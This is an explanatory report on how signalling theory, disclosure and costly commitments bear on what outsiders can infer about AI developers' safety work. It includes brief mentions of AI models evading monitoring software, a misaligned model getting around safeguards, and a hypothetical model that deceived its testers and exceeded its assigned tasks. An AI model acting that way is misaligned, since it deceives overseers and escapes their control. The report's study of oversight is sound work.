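# How secrecy and signalling affect what outsiders can infer about an AI developer's safety work

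## What an outsider is trying to infer

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test their models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards around them and decide when a model is safe enough to use or sell. Most of this work happens out of public view. Outsiders see some of it through published reports, public commitments, product releases and occasional leaks, and have to infer the rest. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s under the name of signalling, where one party knows something about itself that another party wants to know but can only infer from the first party's visible behaviour. In the textbook case, an employer reads a university degree as a sign of ability. With an AI developer, outsiders are trying to infer how well it does its safety work.

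### The observers and what they cannot see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the outsiders who mostly cannot see developers' safety work. Independent researchers and rival developers are outsiders too. They all want to know about this work for different reasons. An insurer has to price a policy, a regulator has to decide whether to open an inquiry, and a rival may want to know whether it has time for another month of testing. In this report, an observer is anyone outside a developer who forms a belief about its safety work.

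A developer can hide its test results, its safety effort or its intentions, and an outsider has to investigate each in a different way.

Of the things an outsider tries to infer, test results are the easiest to picture, because they exist as files the company could hand over. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail for a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

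Outsiders can't directly observe a developer's safety work because it happens inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to know about the models that companies use for their own research, including what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long the models run without a person steering them, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to evade the software that monitors it. A company could answer all of these questions, but an outsider is unlikely to be able to answer any of them from public sources.

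Intentions are harder still to infer. Suppose two developers publish the same ethical commitments, one because it means them and the other because customers and regulators like to hear them. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock asks whether anyone could tell the two apart from the statement alone, and her short answer is no, because observers can't detect intentions (Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*). Even if the staff who drafted a company's commitments are entirely sincere, an observer may learn nothing from the document about what the company will do when a test goes badly a week before a launch.

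The three do not always go together. A developer with good intentions can still spend too little on testing, and one that tests thoroughly can end up with the worst-looking results in the industry because its testing uncovers more problems.

*Opacity* here means withholding information without asserting anything false. *Deception* means acting or speaking so that the observer comes to believe something false. The economist Joel Sobel distinguishes deception from lying in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). He defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, while deception depends on what the audience ends up believing, so a person can do either without the other.

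Developers can have good or bad reasons for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for keeping training data private, but adds that this secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Charnock and colleagues note that details about safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. A company that does its safety work properly may therefore have about as much reason to keep quiet as one that does not, so outsiders may be unable to tell them apart by their secrecy alone.

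### The careful and the careless developer

The problem is simpler if we assume there are only two types of developer. A *careful* developer does the safety work it should, and a *careless* one does not. Only the developer knows its own type, and an outside observer starts by considering the two types equally likely. Real companies fall somewhere in between, and may be careful about biological weapons and careless about something else, but assuming two types makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes the same simplification for rivalry between states over powerful AI. One state is either restrained or aggressive, only that state knows which, and the other has to judge.

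A *signal* is anything the developer visibly says or does that an observer can use to update a belief, such as publishing a safety report. Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones publish a report. Then 90 careful and 30 careless developers publish, so 75% of those who publish are careful. The other 10 careful and 70 careless developers stay silent, so only 12.5% of the silent ones are careful.

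This is Bayes' rule. Written out for any signal, it is:

P(careful | signal) = P(signal | careful) × P(careful) ÷ [P(signal | careful) × P(careful) + P(signal | careless) × P(careless)]

P(signal | careful) and P(signal | careless) are the *likelihoods* of the signal, meaning how often each type of developer would send it. For an observer who starts from even odds, only the ratio between them matters. Here it is 90 to 30, or three to one, which gives a 75% probability that the developer is careful. An observer who started out thinking that only one developer in five was careful would reach about 43% after seeing the same report.

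Suppose instead that secrecy is the norm, so that careful developers publish 20% of the time and careless ones 10%. For an observer who again starts at 50%, a report raises the belief that a developer is careful to 67%. Silence barely changes it. Out of 100 developers of each type, 80 careful and 90 careless ones publish nothing, so the belief falls only to 80 out of 170, or 47%. Silence looks the same from outside in both industries, but it is strong evidence of carelessness in the earlier one and almost worthless as evidence here. What a signal means depends on how often each type of developer would send it, so an observer who has no idea of those rates can't interpret it.

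Such rates are hard to find for real developers, but one study has figures that come close. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these documents with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. Of the changes Zhu traced, three quarters weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. If removals count as weakenings, Bayes' rule implies that a reader who learns that a change went unannounced should raise the probability that it was a weakening from 75% to about 80%. The increase is small because developers also leave about half of their strengthenings unannounced. The estimate is rough because it rests on twelve pairs of documents,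 a language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently of Zhu.

### Separating, pooling and equilibrium

If every careful developer published and no careless one did, a single report would be enough to identify its developer as careful. Game theorists call this outcome *separating* because the two types behave differently and an observer can tell them apart. In a *pooling* outcome, both types behave alike, so the observer learns nothing about a developer's type from its behaviour. The 90% and 30% in the example fall between these two outcomes.

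Developers choose the rates, taking into account how observers will react. Suppose observers treat any safety report as proof of care, and a passable report takes little effort to produce. Careless developers will then start publishing too, so a report will no longer prove anything. Observers who still trust reports will be mistaken, so this situation is unstable. In an *equilibrium*, each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's, and observers' beliefs match how developers behave.

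A signalling game can have several equilibria, and they need not be good ones. For example, companies might all decline to publish because they expect observers to take a lone publisher for a careless company in need of cover. That suspicion may be unfair, but it is never tested because no one publishes. Bayes' rule does not constrain what observers would believe about a publisher, because applying it would require dividing by the probability that someone publishes, which is zero. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, remarks that statisticians usually rule this case out, whereas game theorists have to allow for it because the players themselves decide which signals never occur. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the many equilibria often found in signalling games to this freedom in the observer's beliefs. An outsider therefore cannot deduce what silence or disclosure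 means from AI companies' incentives alone, and also has to know which convention the industry has settled into.

### Accuracy and calibration

We can judge whether secrecy makes an observer's beliefs less reliable by their accuracy or their calibration, two measures that people often confuse. *Accuracy* is how close the beliefs are to the truth. *Calibration* is how well the observer's confidence matches how often they are right. If an observer is well calibrated, about 75% of the developers they give a 75% chance of being careful will turn out to be careful.

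The difference is easiest to see in weather forecasting, where the usual measure of accuracy comes from. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked at ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have had perfect calibration and would have been no use to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier scored forecasts by their squared error, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over the cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constant forecast scores 0.21 and the real forecasts, which told wet days from dry ones fairly well, score about 0.095. Lower is better. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain.)

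The same measure works for beliefs about developers, with 1 for careful and 0 for careless. An observer who learns nothing and stays at 50% is always off by one half, a squared error of 0.25. The table gives the average for several industries, assuming the observer knows the publication rates and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

| Industry | Careful developers that publish | Careless developers that publish | Belief after a report | Belief after silence | Average squared error |
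|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Open | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.156 |
| Secretive | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% | 0.245 |
| Full pooling | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The observer is perfectly calibrated in every row. In the secretive industry this observer knows little, and is aware of knowing little.

An observer who misjudges how much companies normally hide does worse. Someone used to the open industry might move to the secretive one and interpret silence as before. They would give every silent developer a 12.5% chance of being careful, when the true share is 47%. Their average squared error would be 0.348, compared with 0.25 for an observer who ignores the evidence altogether. Secrecy alone makes estimates less accurate but leaves them calibrated. Misjudging how much secrecy is normal makes them miscalibrated as well, even if no developer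 says anything false.

### Signals that nobody meant to send

So far the signal has been a report that a developer decides to publish or withhold. Rosenstock uses the broader term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can convey that their technology, and the way they develop it, are good for society. These include ethics principles, press releases, agreements to independent audits, and anything else outsiders can see, even what a company leaves unsaid and how it chooses to carry out its work. Companies cannot choose which of their outputs other people treat as evidence. People also draw different conclusions from the same output, since an engineer considering a job offer and a regulator will read a press release with different background knowledge.

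An advantage of this view is that observers don't need to know a developer's intentions, which they cannot see. If careful developers do some visible thing more often than careless ones, doing it is evidence of care, whether or not anyone at the company had an audience in mind.

An outsider also has to judge how easily a developer could produce the signal without the conduct it is supposed to indicate, which Rosenstock calls fakeability. She borrows two examples from biology. A gazelle that leaps high into the air on seeing a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot do the same. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. Most signals fall somewhere between these extremes. A page of ethical principles is close to the easily faked extreme, because any company can write one.

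In the running example, a signal is easy to fake when careless developers can raise their publication rate to match that of careful ones. Suppose customers in the open industry begin to favour companies that publish safety reports, and careless developers respond by publishing 80% of the time instead of 30%. A report that used to raise the observer's belief to 75% now raises it to 53%. The average squared error rises from 0.156 to 0.245, the same as in the secretive industry, so the observer learns as little from the existence of a report as if almost nobody published. To learn more, the observer has to look at what the report contains. A legal duty to publish can have the same effect. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as Zhu notes, so an observer can no longer tell companies that obey the law apart by whether they have one.

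Rosenstock connects this kind of decay to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Signals that nobody meant to send have some protection, because no one has yet had a reason to fake them, but it probably lasts only until developers notice that observers are watching. Rosenstock offers a framework but no measurements, and leaves open the empirical question of how long that takes.

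## Promises and costly actions as evidence

Companies make many public statements about safety, and most take almost no money or effort to make. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if it is free to make, binds no one and is impossible to check. "We take safety seriously" is an example. How much an observer can learn from such a statement depends on what the developer wants them to believe.

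### When words are free

Suppose careful and careless developers both want outsiders to think them careful, because customers, regulators and recruits prefer careful companies. Each can publish a bold statement ("safety comes first here") or a modest one. If observers think better of developers that make the bold statement, both types will make it, since neither gives anything up by doing so. Observers who understand this will still put the chance that a developer is careful at 50%. Both statements can remain in use only if observers draw the same conclusion from each. That conclusion must also be 50%, because beliefs after the two statements have to average out to the 50% that observers started with. Adding more statements, or longer ones, doesn't change this.

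*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that free messages can carry information only if different types of sender want different responses from their audience. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which this condition fails. Sally, a job applicant, knows whether her ability is high or low, while the employer initially considers the two equally likely. The employer wants to give the demanding job only to an able applicant, but Sally wants it in either case, perhaps because it pays better. The employer can therefore learn nothing from her claims about her ability, and with the payoffs in the example does best to give her the undemanding job whatever she says, which leaves her worse off if she is able. A careful developer is in the same position if a regulator can't tell it from a careless one and supervises both as if they were careless.

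Real people are more honest than the applicant in this example. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Even a little honesty makes claims somewhat informative. If one careless developer in five won't claim to be careful, then out of 100 developers of each type, 100 careful and 80 careless ones make the claim. An observer who hears it should raise their estimate of the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 56%, and the average squared error across all 200 developers falls from 0.25 to 0.222.

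Too much trust reduces an observer's accuracy by more than this. If every developer of both types makes the claim and the observer responds by moving to 70%, the average squared error rises to 0.29, which is higher than if the observer had ignored the claim.

### Partly shared interests

Cheap talk works well when the speaker would lose by misleading the listener. In Farrell and Rabin's second version of the hiring example, Sally would find the undemanding job boring if she were able and the demanding job stressful if she were less able, so she tells the employer the truth. A developer that asks a government security agency for help against thieves has a similar reason to describe its weaknesses accurately, since a false description would bring it the wrong help.

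Most situations fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows where something lies on a scale and whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. It finds that the speaker in effect reveals only which of several bands the true value falls in, and that more information gets through when their interests are closer.

Suppose the quality of a developer's safety work lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants outsiders to estimate it at 0.1 above the truth. (It might not want a much higher estimate, because that could bring it contracts it can't carry out safely.) Outsiders couldn't take an exact figure from the developer at face value. A developer at 0.4 would say 0.5, outsiders would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then say 0.6, and so on.

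A developer can credibly describe its safety work with two broad statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, developers below 0.3 call their work "weak" and those above 0.3 call it "adequate". Outsiders then estimate the middle of each band, 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose each developer wants outsiders to overestimate its work by 0.1, so a developer at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. It tells the truth because the 0.15 it gets for saying "weak" is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 it would get for saying "adequate". The outsiders' average squared error falls from 0.083 with no communication to 0.031. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05, three bands could work. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, outsiders would learn nothing from its statements.

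Vague language in a safety report is not always evasive, because a company may be able to say credibly that its safeguards are "early-stage" when no one would believe a precise score from it. But even where interests overlap, an audience may ignore what it hears, and speakers then have no reason to choose their words with care. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and one exists in every cheap-talk game. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome implausible when interests coincide and the two sides share a language, because listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

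### Reputations for telling the truth

Developers make statements repeatedly, and outsiders eventually find out whether some of those statements were true. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person benefits from building a reputation for reliability and, in some situations, from later exploiting the trust it brings.

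Suppose a careful developer always reports accurately, and a careless one does so 80% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful should be about 75% confident after five accurate reports. But a careless developer that knows outsiders are tracking its accuracy could report accurately every time, and the observer would then stay at 50% no matter how many reports it made. The accurate reports would still be useful, but the observer would not know how the developer will behave when more is at stake.

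A developer has more reason to lie when it has more to gain. If outsiders' trust is worth 1 unit a year to the developer, and it expects to need that trust for ten more years, then it benefits from a lie that destroys the trust only if the lie gains it more than 10 units. A record of honesty is therefore a better guide to routine matters than to the most important ones. A company that has truthfully reported dozens of minor flaws might still hide one that would stop its biggest launch of the year.

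### Actions that cost one type more

If a developer's statements are not enough evidence, an observer can look for behaviour that a careless developer would not find worth copying. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this is possible, using education as the example. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Acquiring y units of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and in this example education does not affect productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't find the required amount worth acquiring if it is more than 1, and the more productive workers will if it is less than 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly.

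Spence calls the difference in costs "a critical assumption". If education cost both groups the same, everyone would respond to the employer's offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that delays a release for further testing. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 4 to a careful or a careless developer, and a delay costs the careful one 2 and the careless one 6. The careful developer gains 2 by delaying and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one delays. The costs might differ because the careful developer has already planned for the testing and has staff who can use the time. The careless one may have promised its investors an early launch and would have to set up the testing from scratch.

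If the careless developer's cost falls to 3 and observers still treat a delay as proof of care, a careless developer gains 1 by delaying, so every developer delays. Those observers are then wrong about half the developers, and their average squared error is 0.5, twice that of an observer who ignores the delay.

Sensible observers would notice this and start to discount delays. Suppose the value of a reputation is proportional to observers' belief that the developer is careful, so that a 75% belief is worth 3 to the developer. The process then settles when one in three careless developers delays. If there are 100 developers of each type, 100 careful and 33 careless ones delay, so about 75% of those who delay are careful. A 75% belief is worth exactly what the delay costs a careless developer, so no more of them have a reason to delay. A delay is still evidence of care, but it no longer fully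 distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

| Cost of delay to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Careless developers that delay | Belief after a delay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 75% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |

In each row, all careful developers delay, and observers assume that any developer who does not delay is careless. The careful developer makes the same sacrifice in every row, but its delay proves that it is careful in the first row and tells the observer nothing in the last. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals. A rich careless company may find a month's delay easier to bear than a poor careful one does. The most useful signals would be easy for a careful company to send but ruinous for a careless one.

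Safety work that also makes money is harder to interpret. Spence mentions in a footnote that education may bring other benefits, which have to be added to the wage to work out who will acquire it. Suppose the delay also lets engineers fix faults that would have annoyed customers, and that this is worth 3 to either type of developer. The careless developer's net cost then falls from 6 to 3, and the second row applies again. If the commercial benefit is worth more than 4, every careless developer delays too.

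Much of the safety work at AI companies also has some commercial benefit. Good security protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. This work may make the product safer whatever the motive, which is enough for an observer who only wants to know about the product. But cases where safety and profit coincided are little help in predicting what the company will do when they conflict.

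### Four ways to pay for a signal

Costs also differ in when the sender incurs them and whether keeping its word changes them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) combines these two distinctions to get four kinds of costly signal. Political scientists already knew about *sunk costs*, which the sender incurs at the start and can't recover, and *tied hands*, where the sender incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek added *instalment costs*, which the sender incurs in the future whatever happens, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs at the start but can recover by keeping its word.

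In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test models. Building large testing facilities is a sunk cost, and verifying AI systems over many years is an instalment cost. CSET counts investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost. Paying in advance for two months of outside testing might be another, because the developer gets what it paid for only if it holds back the release for those two months.

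Unlike sunk costs, instalment costs fall due after the signal is sent, so the sender may stop paying them. Quek points out that the sender may therefore need a second commitment to make the first believable. For example, a developer that promises to fund a safety team for five years could sign a contract that makes closing the team in year two expensive.

Quek tested how people react to the four kinds of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatens war unless another country withdraws from disputed territory. The threat came with one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

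| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs improved credibility only when the sender could recover them. For the other three kinds of cost, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 was more convincing, although the evidence for instalment costs was weak. Quek suggests that a low-cost signal may make the sender look unable to afford a stronger one. If the same holds for AI companies, a small grant or a week's delay may not persuade anyone.

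A threat that costs nothing is the same threat in all four experiments, yet its rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so participants were evidently also reacting to how Quek worded each one. It is therefore safer to compare ratings along a row than down a column. The participants were also judging threats of war between unnamed countries, which differ considerably from a company's promise to test its models.

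A bigger limitation for this subject is that these experiments measured what people believe, not whether those beliefs were correct. Quek's earlier experiments, which used games with real payoffs, come closer to testing accuracy. Senders who were given a stronger motive to fight were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so the signal was informative. But receivers backed down about equally often with or without it. About half of those who received a free threat also backed down (51% in an online sample and 56% in a laboratory). People can thus give too much weight to messages that are free to send and too little to costly signals, and both mistakes make their beliefs less accurate than the evidence allows.

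CSET's case study of private companies covers the release of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one example, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats this delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid a hurried race. That interpretation is reasonable, because Anthropic gave up a valuable early launch.

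A company can delay a product for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing power or doubts about demand. Outsiders also can't tell that a product was delayed unless they know it was ready. They usually learn this from the company itself, so even when a delay costs the company money, the evidence for it can be cheap talk. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, so an official may mistake an ordinary business decision for a message, or the reverse.

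### How far companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering matters such as testing and security. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that such efforts have not achieved credibility, citing public distrust of AI and policymakers' interest in going further. This evidence shows that the promises failed to reassure people, but it doesn't show that companies broke them.

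Evidence on conduct is more mixed. When researchers scored companies' practices against the eight White House commitments, OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. At least one company scored 100% on six of the commitments, but at least one scored zero on five. Results were especially poor on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Companies that had signed early tended to do better.

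Companies at both ends of the scale had signed, so an observer could infer little about a company's conduct from its signature alone. Low scores are also ambiguous, because an outside scorer may give a zero both to a company that did nothing and to one that did the work but never wrote about it.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risks, tracks their progress in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a framework. The institute judged that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented theirs and that OpenAI was still doing so. It could not tell how much of theirs Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

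Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has published a document. The institute's top rating for implementation, however, relied on companies' answers to a survey. A company that only said it had done everything it promised could have earned the same rating as one that had, so the rating is much weaker evidence than the document's existence.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments companies make in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in a young field, since the comparison industries have had decades of practice.

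The study's second benchmark avoids this problem. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 51%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. At least one company has accepted each of these commitments, so the others can't easily argue that they are impossible, though a commitment may still be harder for some companies than for others.

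The details matter more than the totals to an observer who wants to know whether a framework constrains a company. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something, so such a promise is easy to make and ignore, and careless developers can make it as readily as careful ones.

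The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company could follow a weak document strictly or ignore a strong one, and Stelling and colleagues warn that what companies document may not match what they do. Anthropic's 34% is evidence that it has promised more than Cohere, in terms that outsiders can check more easily. How much outsiders can infer from this about Anthropic's safety work depends on what the company would lose by breaking its promises.

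### The withdrawn pause pledges

Several companies once promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. If such a pause would cost a careless company more than a careful one, this promise should be among the most informative a developer can make. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scorecard concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the panel includes several people with strong concerns about advanced AI. The scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), says company frameworks have "weak teeth" and recommends that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0 of its framework.

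The companies' main explanation is competition. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

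An observer can't easily check this explanation, and a careless company would be glad to use it. But a developer that cares about safety might also sincerely believe that the public is better off if it stays among the leaders. Competition gives careful and careless companies alike more to lose from a pause, so both have a reason to withdraw the promise. When four leading companies do so, the withdrawals do little to help an observer tell which of them are careful.

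A numerical example shows what went wrong with the original promises. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a developer's model will reach the danger threshold. If it does, a careful developer would lose 5 by pausing and a careless one would lose 9, while either would lose 3 in trust by breaking the promise. A reputation for care is still worth 4. Both types would break the promise, because they would lose less than by pausing, so the expected loss from making it is 60% of 3, or 1.8. This is less than the 4 they gain if the promise earns them a reputation for care, so both types make it and the observer learns nothing.

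Now suppose a developer loses 7 if it breaks the promise. The careful developer would pause, at an expected loss of 3, and still finds the promise worth making. The careless one would still break it, but its expected loss of 4.2 is more than the reputation is worth, so it doesn't promise. Outsiders can now tell the two types apart by whether they promise. But a public promise binds a company only to the extent that the company would lose by revising it. If either developer can withdraw the promise beforehand at a loss of 1, both will make it again, because neither ever has to lose more than that.

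Company promises can have some value as evidence because outsiders can make them more expensive to break. A large customer can write a developer's safety framework into its contract and leave if the developer departs from it. Stelling and colleagues note that California law now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. These penalties may also discourage good promises. Brundage observes that convincing signals may require developers to give up flexibility they are unwilling to lose, and a careful company that expects conditions to change might prefer to promise less.

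Openly withdrawing a promise also has a benefit. If a company no longer intends to pause, an observer who reads its new policy will predict its behaviour better than one who still relies on the old promise. The observer learns this only if the company is clear about the change, and Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that companies' own accounts leave out most of the changes that weakened them. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

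### Cancelling a release

A developer can also make a visible sacrifice without having promised anything, by cancelling a launch. A company might shelve a model a month before its planned release because it did poorly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For example, the model might have deceived its testers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

If a company held back a model because tests showed that it deceived users or exceeded its instructions, that would be better evidence of its concern for safety than a statement of principles, because the company would be giving up a product launch in a competitive market. How much better depends on what a company that cared only about sales would have done with the same results. It might have held the model back too, because customers increasingly let AI models act on their behalf and have good reason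 to avoid one that behaves this way. The company would also give up less if it could release an improved model a month or two later.

Suppose a careful developer would shelve such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 45% of the time. An observer who initially thought the developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after seeing the model shelved, raise the probability that it is careful to 67%. Someone who thinks a careless company would almost never have cancelled the launch should raise it further, while someone who thinks the model was unsellable should hardly change it. The evidence would be clearer if the model had been dangerous in a way customers did not mind, such as by helping with weapons research, because then only concern for safety or fear of the law would explain the decision.

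Outsiders can learn from a cancellation only if they know the company had planned a launch. A developer that cancels a dangerous model before outsiders have heard of it may lose as much as if they had known, but get no credit, because they will see only that it released nothing.

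## What silence about safety reveals

Outsiders also have to interpret what a developer leaves unpublished. The earlier examples assumed how often careful and careless developers publish, but economists have worked out what companies will publish when disclosure is voluntary. Under some conditions, companies will publish nearly everything, because sensible observers assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

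### From the best developer down to the worst

The argument applies to *verifiable disclosure*, which means releasing evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot fake, such as test results that an independent laboratory has confirmed.

In a simple example, five developers' safety work scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each can publish proof of its score for free and wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which. While nobody publishes, they rate every developer at the average, 0.5, so the developer at 0.9 gains by publishing. Outsiders then rate the other four at their average, 0.4, so the developer at 0.7 publishes too. The remaining three average 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 publishes. The last two average 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 publishes. Only the developer at 0.1 stays silent, and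 everyone can tell its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or state a minimum, but cannot lie. Buyers should infer that a box labelled "at least six" contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven, and that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers will assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller might as well state the true number. The result doesn't depend on competition or reputation, because the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

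Milgrom (1981) proved the same thing in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what to show a decision-maker. The reasoning is that any developer can get outsiders to estimate its quality correctly by publishing everything, so none will accept being underestimated. Outsiders who reason correctly are right on average, so they could overestimate some developers only if they underestimated others. They therefore estimate every developer's quality correctly.

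Withholding information does not by itself make outsiders' inferences less reliable. If every careful developer could prove its care without any drawback, all of them would do so, and outsiders could be certain that any silent developer was careless. Even if half the industry published nothing, the average squared error of outsiders' estimates would be 0.

The result depends on demanding conditions. Grossman's evidence has to be something a third party could check, such as the weight of a diamond, unlike a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A developer can prove that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, but not that the model is "safe". Grossman suggests that a warranty can substitute for proof where proof is impossible. A carmaker can't easily show that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker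 that offers less than full cover. An AI company could similarly promise to compensate its customers, though many of the people a dangerous model might harm would not be customers.

Milgrom noted another condition, which is that the buyer in his model can detect any withholding. This amounts to being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know," which outsiders can rarely do with an AI company.

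### When publishing has a price

From here on, let the quality of a developer's safety work be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If publishing has no drawbacks, every developer with quality above 0 still ends up publishing. If all those below 0.5 stayed silent, outsiders would estimate their quality at 0.25, the average for that group. Those above 0.25 would then publish, outsiders would lower their estimate of the rest to 0.125, and so on down to 0.

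However, publishing usually has a cost, because staff have to write the report and rivals may learn from it. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the model in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general condition, which is easy to solve here. Call the cost c, and let T be the quality below which developers stay silent. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's quality as T/2, the midpoint of the range below T. A developer at T must be indifferent between publishing, which gets it T − c, and staying silent, which gets it T/2. So T − c = T/2, and T = 2c.

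If publishing costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and outsiders estimate them all at 0.1. The estimates are still very accurate, with an average squared error below 0.001. If publishing costs 0.3, everyone below 0.6 stays silent, including some better-than-average developers. A developer at 0.55 would get 0.25 from publishing, after subtracting the cost, but gets 0.3 by staying silent. The average squared error rises to 0.018. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes and the error is 0.083, the same as with no communication.

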